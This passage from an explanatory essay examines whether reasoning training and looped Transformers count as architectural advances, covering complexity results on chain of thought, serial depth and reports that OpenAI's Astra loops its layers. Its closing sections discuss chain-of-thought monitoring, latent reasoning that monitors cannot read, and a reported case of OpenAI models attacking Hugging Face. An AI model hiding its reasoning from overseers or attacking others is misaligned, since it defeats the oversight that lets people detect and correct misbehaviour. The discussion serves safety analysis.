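Epoch AI's essay uses this history to respond to two possibilities that the philosopher Toby Ord had raised. In one, pre-training reaches its limits and companies put their next large increases in compute into answering users' questions. Each additional customer would then cost more to serve, which would weaken the advantage of size and might leave room for smaller companies. In the other, companies use most of their compute internally, with each reasoning model generating material to train the next. The essay predicts neither. Ege Erdil, also of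 Epoch AI, had found that under the earlier methods a company does best when it uses similar amounts of compute to train models and to run them. The essay extends this finding to reasoning models, but only as a guess, noting that there was very little data.

This is a sensible argument about the economics of AI companies, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the technical change was. According to the essay, no algorithmic innovation had upset the companies' business model on its own. If so, the Transformer hadn't either, so this standard can't show that reasoning models were a smaller advance than the Transformer.

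The essay is also less dismissive than its conclusion suggests. It calls the rise of reasoning models perhaps the most significant AI development of the preceding year, and the success of reinforcement learning "a critical discovery". Earlier attempts to improve language models' reasoning with tree search had brought only modest gains, so it was notable that a much simpler method worked. But the essay questions how far the gains would extend. It predicts rapid progress on "pure reasoning tasks", which draw on knowledge found in the training text and have solutions that are easy to check. It expects slower progress on work such as video editing. Manuals explain the software, but little is written about how an editor judges whether a cut works, and feedback on each decision is slow and expensive.

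### A workaround for the Transformer's limits

Jerry Tworek worked on o1 and o3 at OpenAI. Rohan Anil was one of the leaders of pre-training for Google's Gemini models. They founded Core Automation, which aims to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, and architectures that scale better than Transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. The fullest account of their thinking is a Chinese article about a video interview with them, 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). The title says that two leading figures in large models have left OpenAI and Google to compete on the next architecture. The article mostly paraphrases the founders, so some of its sharper phrases may be the outlet's own. Their argument has two strands, Anil's about depth and Tworek's about learning:

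1. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, from a few dozen to about a hundred. Information can go through only that many steps in a row before the network has to produce a token.
2. Hard problems can require more steps. A chain of thought supplies them, because each token the model writes starts another pass through the layers.
3. This is a slow and expensive way to add steps, since the model must write the tokens one at a time and needs more of them for harder problems.
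4. A model's weights stay essentially fixed after release, so it has no reliable way to turn what it meets in use into lasting ability. Reasoning training takes place before release and does not change this.
5. Both limits come from the way today's models are designed, and overcoming them will take a new design.
6. The largest change since the Transformer is therefore still to come.

The argument about depth uses the test of whether a system can compute something new. The conclusion is a prediction that some later network will pass the test of structure, and perhaps that the field will then abandon today's methods. But according to 机器之心, the founders think the next architecture need not discard the Transformer entirely.

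Anil regards long written reasoning as a patch for networks that pre-training leaves with too little depth for hard problems. In this view, reinforcement learning teaches them to make up the difference by writing more tokens. This gives considerable support to those who rank reasoning models with the Transformer. If every additional token really adds depth, reasoning training taught Transformers to use depth that their layers alone could not provide, and Anil's objection is to how many tokens this takes. Theorists have proved results about whether the added depth is real.

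Building the depth into the network may also slow training, because more steps would have to run in strict sequence, as they do in recurrent networks. Anil says that a design that is better in theory has no practical value if it can't run efficiently on real hardware, and he wants researchers to plan the network, pre-training, reinforcement learning and hardware together.

#### Learning after release

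Tworek's complaint would remain even if added depth took no extra compute. He used to be what 机器之心 calls a "reinforcement learning maximalist", who believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece. In 2024 he thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might arrive in 2025. He changed his mind after watching models improve in the laboratory without becoming equally reliable outside it. The Decoder reports that he now thinks AGI will require continuous learning and could arrive by 2029.

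He explains the gap by how laboratories work. Researchers decide what a model should be able to do, design training tasks for it, and then measure progress on similar tasks, so scores go up. Users bring vaguer problems, in combinations that nobody planned for. When the model fails, the company collects examples of the failure, adds them to the training data and releases a new version, so the company learns from the failure rather than the model in use. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* quotes Tworek saying in a podcast that when a model gets stuck, "you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly".

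Current models can adapt after training in two ways, and Tworek finds both inadequate. The first is in-context learning, in which the model uses new information that the user puts into the conversation. This is flexible and does not change the weights, but the space is limited. Tworek's example is a coding assistant, which eventually has to compress or clear its record of the session. He does not count remembering only the last few dozen minutes as long-term learning. The second is to keep fine-tuning the model on new data. This changes the weights, but it takes a lot of data and computation, and new lessons can overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

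Tworek wants to build the ability to learn into the architecture, so that a model could update itself from a few examples while keeping what it already knows. He doubts that reinforcement learning alone can do this. Practising a football kick resembles reinforcement learning, because the player tries, sees where the ball goes and adjusts. Someone learning mathematics may instead read a definition, compare it with others and think about it until it makes sense, without outside reward or thousands of repetitions. Tworek infers that the brain probably uses several learning mechanisms, and that AI may also need more than one.

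He has inside knowledge of these models, which gives his account some weight. But researchers could measure how much of a laboratory gain carries over to ordinary use, and his impression is no substitute for that measurement. The inference from "models don't keep learning" to "we need a new architecture" is weaker still. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, agrees that models don't keep learning and has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that do. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. If he is right, changing how models learn might remove one of the two limits without changing the network. That would raise the same question as o1 did about whether a new way of training counts as a change in architecture.

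Core Automation is not alone in looking for a successor to the Transformer. Lorica (2026) interviews Zuzanna Stamirowska in *What Comes After Transformers?* She is chief executive of Pathway, which is working on models that learn from experience and reason in latent space, meaning in their internal vectors instead of in written words. Reports of a modified network in OpenAI's Astra suggest that large developers are also interested in changing the design. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, takes the opposing position, which is stated in the title of Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. Most of these people have a stake in the answer. Founders raising money for a new architecture have a reason to criticize the old one, and OpenAI's researchers have a reason to think highly of reasoning models.

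### Differences in wording

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the terms are defined. Someone can consistently believe that reasoning training left the network alone, that it was a larger advance than the Transformer, and that a better network will one day be a larger advance than either. Kaiser ranks reasoning models as the next step in power after the Transformer while calling them the same models. Epoch AI published both the comparison with the Transformer and the essay on continuity, which mostly address different questions. The comparison estimates how much better models became for a given amount of training compute, while the essay is about whether companies would have to rearrange their spending. Training compute could become ten times as effective without companies changing their business model.

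The word "learning" causes similar confusion. When Tworek says models can't learn from mistakes, he means that their mistakes don't produce a lasting change in the model. This can sound false because R1 can notice an error in its algebra and start again, but that correction exists only in the text of one answer and doesn't change R1's weights.

Part of the disagreement between McGrew and Tworek may also be about the definition of AGI. Tworek says he would not call a system AGI unless it could get itself unstuck on a hard problem. Under a looser definition, the existing breakthroughs might be enough. But they also seem to disagree about how far today's methods can go.

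### Disagreements about fact

Agreeing on definitions would leave several questions open, and the answers would strengthen some positions and weaken others.

1. Does writing out steps let a Transformer solve problems that it could not solve in a single pass with any setting of its weights? Kaiser and Anil both assume that it adds real computing power. If they are right, "the same models" is true of the network but misleading about what the whole system can do.

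2. Can a modified network provide the same depth at a lower cost? The charge that reasoning training is a patch depends on this. If every alternative is slower to train or no cheaper to run, written reasoning may be the best solution available.

3. Does lasting learning after release require a new network? Tworek expects the answer to lie in the architecture and Sutton in the learning algorithm. Long contexts and stored notes might also prove good enough for most purposes, which would make the limit less important than either of them thinks.

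4. How much training compute was reasoning training worth, and how much was the Transformer worth by the same measure? Epoch AI's comparison needs both numbers.

5. Did AI progress speed up when reasoning models arrived, and did it stay faster? A one-time jump would fit the continuity argument well, while a lasting increase in pace would favour Todd.

6. Does reinforcement learning give models abilities that they would not otherwise have had? If longer thinking can stand in for a larger training run, as the 2023 estimate implies, reasoning models may mostly have brought forward results that larger base models would have reached later. Todd accepts that extra thinking time can "pull forward" abilities in this way. But he also expects reinforcement learning to take models beyond human ability in coding and scientific reasoning, because it does not depend on a supply of human examples.

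## Whether writing out steps lets a Transformer compute more

The best argument for calling reasoning training architectural is that writing out steps may let a Transformer solve problems it otherwise couldn't. Each token of a chain of thought starts another pass through the layers, so a Transformer that writes before it answers can take more steps in sequence than one that answers at once. If some problems need those extra steps, no setting of the weights would let the network solve them in a single pass. Feeding the network's output back into it would then make it a more powerful machine, even with the same weights.

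### Following a ball under shuffled cups

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups in a row, and someone swaps two cups at a time. The ball starts at position 2, and the swaps are 2 with 4, 1 with 4, 3 with 5, and 1 with 3. The ball moves to 4, then to 1, stays there during the third swap, and ends at 3. Tracking the ball this way takes *n* sequential steps for *n* swaps, because each position depends on the one before.

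A Transformer can do the same if it writes down one position per swap. For each new token, attention looks up the last position written and the next swap on the list, and a small feed-forward network computes the ball's new position. This takes the same number of layers for 4 swaps as for 4,000.

A Transformer that must answer immediately processes the whole list of swaps together. If there are more swaps than layers, it can't follow the ball one swap per layer, so it needs a shortcut. With two cups, it only has to count the swaps, because the ball ends where it began if the number is even. Mathematicians know more elaborate shortcuts for three and four cups. For five or more, nobody has found a method that takes a fixed number of steps however long the list is, and most complexity theorists believe none exists.

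The network can still save time with five cups by combining swaps in pairs. It combines swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement at the same time as 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on, then combines the results in pairs again. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit, so a network with a fixed number of layers will not have enough of them for a long enough list.

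In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-style Transformers on a similar task, in which each step could rearrange all five objects. Networks that answered directly were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five positions. Networks that wrote out the arrangement after every step solved the task, even with few layers. The researchers also trained networks to predict the intermediate arrangements without reading them back before answering. That did not work well either, so the benefit came from reading the results back and not just from the extra information in training.

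### From TC⁰ to P

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. The class TC⁰ contains problems that a circuit of simple gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow with the input's length, but no faster than some fixed power of it. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and "majority", which checks whether most of the gate's inputs are 1. Such circuits can count, sort and multiply long numbers, because these tasks can be split into parts that run in parallel. They can't carry out a sequence of steps that gets longer with the input.

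The class P is believed to be much larger. It contains the yes-or-no problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

A Transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰. Each of its layers consists of sums, products and comparisons, which a few layers of gates can carry out, so a fixed number of Transformer layers amounts to a circuit of fixed depth. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had shown this in earlier work. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then worked out how much the Transformer gains from writing before it answers. For an input of *n* tokens, their results are:

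| Tokens written first | What a Transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Two cups |
| About log *n* | At most, problems that need memory proportional to log *n* | None known that the extra tokens make solvable |
| About *n* | Includes every problem solvable by reading the input once with a fixed amount of memory | Five cups |
| About *n*² | Includes tracing routes through a network of one-way links | Whether one can drive from A to B |
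| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P | Evaluating a long circuit gate by gate |

The second row shows that a few written steps add little. Li and colleagues explain that a parallel circuit can try every possible short chain at once and keep the consistent one. Ten yes-or-no tokens, for example, can form only 1,024 chains, but 1,000 tokens can form far too many to try.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the result about P by showing that a Transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The Transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. Each token records only the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved, rather than the whole tape. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the Transformer uses attention to add up all the past moves and then looks up the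 latest token that wrote to that position.

Li and colleagues instead have the Transformer imitate a circuit by writing one token for the output of each gate. Each written result re-enters at the bottom layer, so all the layers can process it. They use this to explain an earlier experiment by Jason Wei's team at Google, in which a model wrote a row of dots in place of reasoning and did no better than when answering directly. The dots gave the model more passes through the network but carried no results from one pass to the next.

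#### Assumptions

These theorems are about idealized Transformers, and the results depend on the details. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the network's numbers grow with the logarithm of the text's length, which is just enough to represent positions and counts. The limits they prove on what a Transformer can do also apply to ordinary designs, but their constructions assume that attention averages equally over the best-matching tokens, that a token can't attend to itself, and that the network normalizes its vectors in a slightly more general way than usual.

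Li and colleagues mainly study networks with a fixed number of bits per number, which is closer to how real chips work. If such a network answers at once, it can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. It can't count swaps reliably, so it fails to track even two cups once the list of swaps is long enough. With polynomially many written steps, it can solve every problem in P. It can also solve somewhat more, because the theorem allows different weights for each input length. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists other choices that can change such results, including how the network represents positions and which kind of attention it uses.

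The five-cup result also depends on the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes. NC¹ contains the problems solvable by circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as in the pairwise method, and following the ball is as hard as any of them. If the two classes were the same, there would be a shortcut for five cups. Ruling this out means showing that every possible circuit of fixed depth fails. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow describes the same difficulty with P versus NP, where a proof would have to cover "every possible set of weights".

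As late as September 2026, *Topology inside NC$^1$* (2026) described as open the even more basic question of whether certain circuits no stronger than TC⁰ can solve every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results that an internal OpenAI model had produced by October, includes no separation of TC⁰ from NC¹ among its computer science titles. The question may not stay open for long. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) reports that AI proved a series of impossibility results in November, including one about matrix multiplication that he had not expected to be much easier than P versus NP.

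For networks with a fixed number of bits, writing out steps provably lets the same design solve problems it otherwise could not, and the proof doesn't rely on any conjecture. Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones, but a Transformer that writes down a running answer can.

### Counting serial depth

If each layer counts as one step, a network with 100 layers offers a serial depth of 100 steps per token. If it writes 10,000 tokens before answering, and each pass builds on the token before, the total is

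$$100 \times 10{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

This is an upper limit. In much of a chain of thought, the model repeats the question, checks earlier work or explores an approach it then drops, so the longest sequence of steps that the answer depends on may be far shorter.

A layer is also a crude unit, since it contains many smaller operations. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary operations instead. Multiplying two numbers takes one step, while adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n*, because a circuit can add separate pairs at the same time. Opaque serial depth is the number of steps on the longest path from one readable token to the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, their upper bounds on this depth range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

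With a slightly different definition, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard Transformer with *L* layers, vectors of length *d* and a text of *S* tokens:

$$\text{depth}\approx L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\right)$$

For 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600 steps. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth, while doubling the length of the vectors would add only 400 steps. By this measure, writing 10,000 tokens still multiplies the depth by up to 10,000, to 86 million steps.

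Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of a single pass has grown slowly in open models. None of the open reasoning models had a depth above 17,000. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Developers have mostly added serial depth by having models write more, although they can also loop the layers. This supports ranking reasoning models highly, because the text a model writes before answering has grown from a few hundred tokens to many thousands, while the depth of a pass has at most roughly doubled.

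### The token bottleneck

Inside a Transformer, results move up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down. At a new token, layer 40 can use what layer 39 computed at an earlier token, but not what layer 90 computed there. Results from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the token the program samples. Any chain of computation with more steps than the network has layers must therefore pass through at least one sampled token.

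A token carries little information. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each one conveys at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. The vector that produced it might hold 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 131,000 bits. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) points out that this vector reflects the probabilities of all possible next tokens, while the sampled token records only which one the program picked.

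Seventeen bits is enough for the cups, since recording one of five positions takes fewer than three. The model has to write many tokens to pass on a chess position or a half-finished calculation. The result about P shows that the bottleneck doesn't restrict which problems a Transformer can eventually solve, because it can keep writing and look back at what it wrote. But the bottleneck can make the process slower and use more computation.

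*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (2026) gives some idea of how much is lost by passing back only the sampled token. It fed the top vector back into the bottom layer along with the token. The resulting models, with a billion weights, matched or came close to standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. That is a worthwhile saving in training data, but it comes from small models and is modest compared with the difference between a 17-bit token and a 131,000-bit vector.

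Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that the bottleneck also lets people monitor long serial reasoning, because the reasoning has to pass through a chain of thought they can read. This works only as long as the text continues to reflect the reasoning.

### Capacity and learned use

The theorems concern Transformers that generate text one token at a time, as OpenAI's first GPT did in 2018. Reasoning training isn't among their assumptions. Li and colleagues analyse a design very close to GPT-2, from 2019, and Merrill and Sabharwal published their proof almost a year before o1 came out. The early models had less room to write. The first GPT had 12 layers and could handle 512 tokens of text, which allows at most about 6,000 layer steps. But GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, could handle 128,000 tokens.

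Writing out steps therefore passes the second test, whether a system can compute something it could not compute before, but reasoning training does not. DeepSeek-V3-Base has the same layers as R1 and generates text the same way, so with R1's weights it could do anything R1 does. The added capacity comes from feeding the output back in as input, which every text-generating Transformer does.

The theorems also apply less directly to practical problems than they might seem to, because they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. For 1,000 swaps, the pairwise method needs only 10 rounds, which a 100-layer network can probably complete in a single pass. A network would run out of layers much sooner on a problem such as evaluating a long circuit gate by gate, for which nobody knows a comparable shortcut. "Polynomially many" tokens can also be too many to generate in practice. For an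 input of 1,000 tokens, *n*² is already a million, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that a polynomial number of passes through a large Transformer is probably impractical.

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge this and suggest studying whether reinforcement learning might help models use the power of a chain of thought. The cup experiment shows that training can succeed, but the conditions were easy because Li and colleagues designed the intermediate steps themselves and trained the network to reproduce them. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning included no such examples, so the model had to learn useful steps from rewards for the final answer.

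Written steps may also help for reasons unrelated to how much the model can compute. According to *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024), a chain of thought lets a Transformer learn a task from fewer examples. A better score with written steps therefore does not prove that the model had too few layers to answer directly.

Long chains also require each step to be very reliable. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes 1,000 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. With 99.99% accuracy per step, that rises to about 90%. A base model may therefore have the capacity for a long calculation but almost never finish one correctly. Reasoning training can help by making individual steps more accurate and teaching the model to go back when something looks wrong, as R1-Zero learned to do.

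People who rank reasoning models with the Transformer can therefore reply that capacity is worth little until someone finds a way to use it. The Transformer's own history supports this, because the recurrent networks it replaced had more serial depth for reading a long passage, and it gave that up for faster training. If potential serial depth were the measure of progress, the Transformer would have been a step backwards. It succeeded because training could make good use of the capacity it had, and reasoning training deserves credit for the same reason. Merrill and Sabharwal describe a written token as "a kind of recurrent state", so a chain of thought restores some of the lost serial depth.

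This reply is persuasive about how much reasoning training mattered, but that doesn't make the training a change in architecture. The feedback loop already existed, and reasoning training taught models to use it well. Some of the credit also belongs to the prompting methods of 2022.

o1's gains roughly fit the theory. They were large in competition mathematics, where one result builds on another, and small on MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall. But OpenAI's choice of training tasks could have produced the same pattern, and MMLU left less room for improvement. A better test would compare equally difficult problems that differ only in how many steps have to happen in sequence.

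## Looped Transformers and the change to the network itself

A model that writes out its steps sends its own output back through the same layers, one token at a time. A looped Transformer repeats some of its layers before it produces a token, which changes the network and not just its training. In September 2026, reports that OpenAI had built its GPT-6 Astra model this way added support for the view that the real change in architecture is only now happening.

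### Running the same layers again

A typical looped Transformer has three parts. Entry layers process the tokens' vectors once. A middle block, often just a few layers, then updates the vectors, and its output becomes its own next input. After *r* passes through the block, exit layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token. If *x* is the text, *e* the output of the entry layers and *s*ᵢ the internal state after *i* passes, then

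$$e=\mathrm{Entry}(x),\qquad s_i=\mathrm{Block}(s_{i-1},e)\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,r,\qquad p=\mathrm{Exit}(s_r)$$

The model receives *e* again on every pass, so the original text stays available however much the state has changed. Simpler designs, such as Nanbeige4.2-3B, just send the vectors through the whole stack of layers a second time.

Each pass applies the same weights to different vectors, so it can compute something different. Suppose the model is asked where the author of *Hamlet* was born. On the first pass, the block might retrieve "Shakespeare", and on the second, the same weights could look up where Shakespeare was born. In an ordinary network, the second lookup works only if the birthplace is stored in a later layer than the author.

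Suppose a network has two entry layers, a block of four layers that it runs three times, and two exit layers, with 100 million weights in each layer. It has 8 layers but applies 2 + 3 × 4 + 2 = 16. The table compares it with ordinary networks of 8 and 16 layers, counting two operations each time a weight is used and leaving out the operations that compare tokens.

| | Ordinary, 8 layers | Looped, 8 layers | Ordinary, 16 layers |
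|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 800 million | 800 million | 1.6 billion |
| Layer steps in sequence per token | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Operations per token | 1.6 billion | 3.2 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Sets of keys and values stored per token | 8 | 16 | 16 |

The last row is about the cache, the memory in which a Transformer keeps the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so it doesn't have to recompute them. Each pass produces different keys and values, so looping doesn't shrink the cache. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of Raschka's long article on Astra, makes the same comparison for Nanbeige. Nanbeige's makers tried sharing one cache between the two passes, which halved the memory, but the model did worse. Looping doesn't reduce the resources needed for training either, because the error signal has to travel back through every pass.

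A looped network saves only the memory for the weights compared with an ordinary network of the same depth. It runs more steps in sequence than an ordinary network of the same size, so it needs more computation.

### From Universal Transformers to Inkling

The idea is almost as old as the Transformer. In 2018, Mostafa Dehghani, Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer, which applied one layer repeatedly and could stop early at positions that needed less work. It beat the original Transformer by 0.9 BLEU points on English-to-German translation. But for years afterwards, developers of large language models preferred to add separate layers, because this usually gave better results for the same amount of computation.

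Jonas Geiping and colleagues revived the idea on a larger scale in 2025. They trained a model with 3.5 billion weights on 800 billion tokens. It has two entry layers, a repeated block of four layers, and two exit layers. During training, they chose the number of passes through the block at random, averaging about 32, so that the finished model could work with different numbers of passes. At 32 passes, it applies 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers.

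The model solved essentially none of the school maths problems in GSM8K with one pass and more than a third with 32. Scores on an easier test of everyday inference levelled off after about eight passes. The one-pass result exaggerates the benefit of looping, because the researchers had trained the model to run with many more passes. They also trained an ordinary network with the same layers on the same data. After 180 billion tokens, the ordinary network solved about 2% of the maths problems and the looped model about 10%. This comparison is fairer, but the looped model used many times more computation per token. The result shows how much looping improves a network with a given number of weights, but a larger ordinary model might have used the same computation better.

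*Looped Transformers*, an online primer, follows the idea from Geiping's model to Ouro, a model family ByteDance released in 2025, and then to Parcae, a 2026 project on keeping looped training stable. Ouro's larger model has 2.6 billion weights and uses four passes. Nanbeige uses two, as does Loopie, a 20-billion-weight model from July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents a model whose middle layers run three times for every token. The company released the weights in November and reported that the model beat every other open model with under 100 billion weights on a demanding software-engineering benchmark. Google's Mixture-of-Recursions instead uses a small learned router to give hard tokens more passes than easy ones.

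### Why most models loop only a few times

Developers have settled on two to four passes because each extra pass helps much less than the one before. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's makers found two passes to be the best trade-off, because more passes brought small gains and made training much slower. Raschka also reports that the looped model still had only about 75% of the token efficiency of a standard architecture.

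Pre-training experiments that kept the total depth fixed and varied the number of passes from one to eight give a rough exchange rate. In predicting text, *r* passes through one block were worth about *r*^0.46 separate blocks. For four passes,

$$4^{0.46}\approx 1.9$$

so the model does the computation of four blocks and gets the benefit of about two. In these experiments, a looped model with 410 million weights and four passes performed about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million. That is a useful saving for someone who wants to run a model on a laptop. For a company whose main limit is computation, separate blocks would have been the better purchase.

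Prediction scores may undervalue looping, however, because predicting text well depends heavily on stored facts, and extra passes add no room to store them. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues found in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a looped model could match an ordinary one that used the same amount of computation on reasoning tasks, where reapplying a skill matters more than knowing many facts. Ouro's developers found something similar in synthetic tests, where looping helped their models combine facts but not store more of them.

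Looping can help even a network that was trained without it. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) took models that had gained layers during training and repeated a middle block when running them, which raised scores on simple reasoning tasks by up to a factor of two. An engineer can therefore improve some models by changing their architecture after training, without changing the weights.

Running a looped model for many passes tends to make it worse. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes "latent overthinking", in which later passes overwrite correct intermediate results and sometimes undo a finished solution. The paper proposes a connection that learns which earlier states to keep and how much of each update to accept. With it, a network of only 7 million weights solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving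 beyond 20,000 steps. Sudoku is unusually well suited to repeated correction because the grid is small and the rules never change, so the result shows that very deep looping can work but does not yet show that it works for language.

### When more passes add computing power

A network that always makes two or three passes still has a fixed depth, so in theory it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, like any other Transformer that answers without writing out steps first. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that letting the number of passes grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length is enough to solve some problems that, on standard conjectures, no fixed-depth Transformer can solve.

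Tracking the ball under five cups is one of them, because each pass can carry out one round of the pairwise method. Another is finding out whether a route connects two points in a network.

Writing the same number of tokens has no known benefit of this kind, because each token adds only a few bits to the text, while each pass updates the vectors at every position at once. If the input contains 1,000 swaps, the first pass can combine 500 pairs of them in parallel.

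Looping can also imitate written reasoning. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a looped model can reproduce a chain of thought *m* tokens long in *m* passes, given *m* blank tokens to work in and slightly larger vectors. Looping could therefore replace written reasoning, but replacing 10,000 tokens this way would take 10,000 passes, and most looped language models make fewer than five.

### Feeding vectors back in place of tokens

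Researchers have also tried to keep the sequence of reasoning steps but drop the words. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in which the model uses the vector from its top layer as the next input instead of sampling a token. They first trained a small GPT-2 model on written steps and then replaced the steps with vectors, a few at a time.

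On GSM8K, Coconut scored about 34%, while the same model with a written chain of thought scored about 43%. On a logic task that required planning ahead, Coconut scored 97%, compared with 78% for the written chain of thought. Coconut probably did better there because a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written token commits the model to one. However, *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that existing methods of this kind fall behind written reasoning in models above a billion weights.

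Coconut doesn't change the layers, only what passes between positions in the text. A 16-layer model that feeds back 100 vectors can run 1,600 layer steps in a row without writing any text. A looped Transformer normally has to write a token before it can continue. The looped network in the table gets 16 layer steps per token, so any longer calculation must pass through a token it has written.

The distinction depends on how the model caches keys and values. Some designs save memory by letting early passes on a new token read keys and values that later passes stored for previous tokens. Information can then flow from the top of the network back to the bottom without going through a written token, so limiting the passes per token no longer limits the length of the hidden calculation. Nanbeige avoids this by keeping a separate cache for each pass.

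### The reports about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that a new technique had improved the model and would also make it reveal less of its thinking. The article, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, started the public argument. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reported that an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development had identified the technique as recurrent depth, another name for looping.

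Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026) translates the whole reply and dates it to 2 September. Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also said the ability to monitor chains of thought was fragile and getting worse, for reasons unrelated to architecture.

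He did not deny that Astra loops, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed back to the post. Kahn's report in *Fortune* came closer to a confirmation. Pachocki and several colleagues told him that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, and Pachocki promised further details of the architecture. At the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credited work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The evidence for looping in Astra is therefore one anonymous source and OpenAI's remarks about limiting it. This is fairly good evidence that the model loops, but poor evidence of how much.

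A factor of two is a small gain for a calculation with no shortcut, because twice the depth allows only twice as many steps. The gain is much larger for problems like the cups, where ten extra rounds of pairing are enough to go from 1,000 swaps to a million. Pachocki's figure is good evidence that Astra still needs to write out long calculations, but outsiders can't tell from it how much more the model can do before it writes anything.

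Safety researchers objected because developers rely on written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and nobody can read reasoning that stays in the network's vectors. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Pachocki co-wrote, calls this monitoring imperfect but promising and recommends that developers consider how their design choices affect it (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes his co-authorship). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that chains of thought had been one of the few ways to reconstruct how OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines, if the report was true. Several others worried more about the precedent than about Astra, since competitors could copy the technique and add passes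 until the reasoning was completely hidden.

### Whether looping hides reasoning

Raschka thinks the alarm was misplaced because repeating layers adds computation before each token, just as extra ordinary layers do, without suppressing the chain of thought. A model that makes more passes may need to write less, but so may a larger model. 华尔街见闻 compares two versions of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6. Luna writes 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret. Raschka attributes Astra's shorter chains mainly to a stronger model making fewer mistakes and backtracking less. The same article acknowledges that Astra's system card reports a decline in how well its reasoning can be monitored, but the article finds no evidence that looping caused it.

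He is right that a 22-layer network with two passes has no more hidden steps than a 44-layer network with one. But looping could still have a specific benefit, such as a second chance to look up a fact. Rohan Subramani tested how much Astra could do without any written reasoning, using 24 questions that he mostly made up himself to make leaked answers unlikely. He told Astra and Sol to answer immediately, checked that neither had used reasoning tokens, and ran each question at least 20 times.

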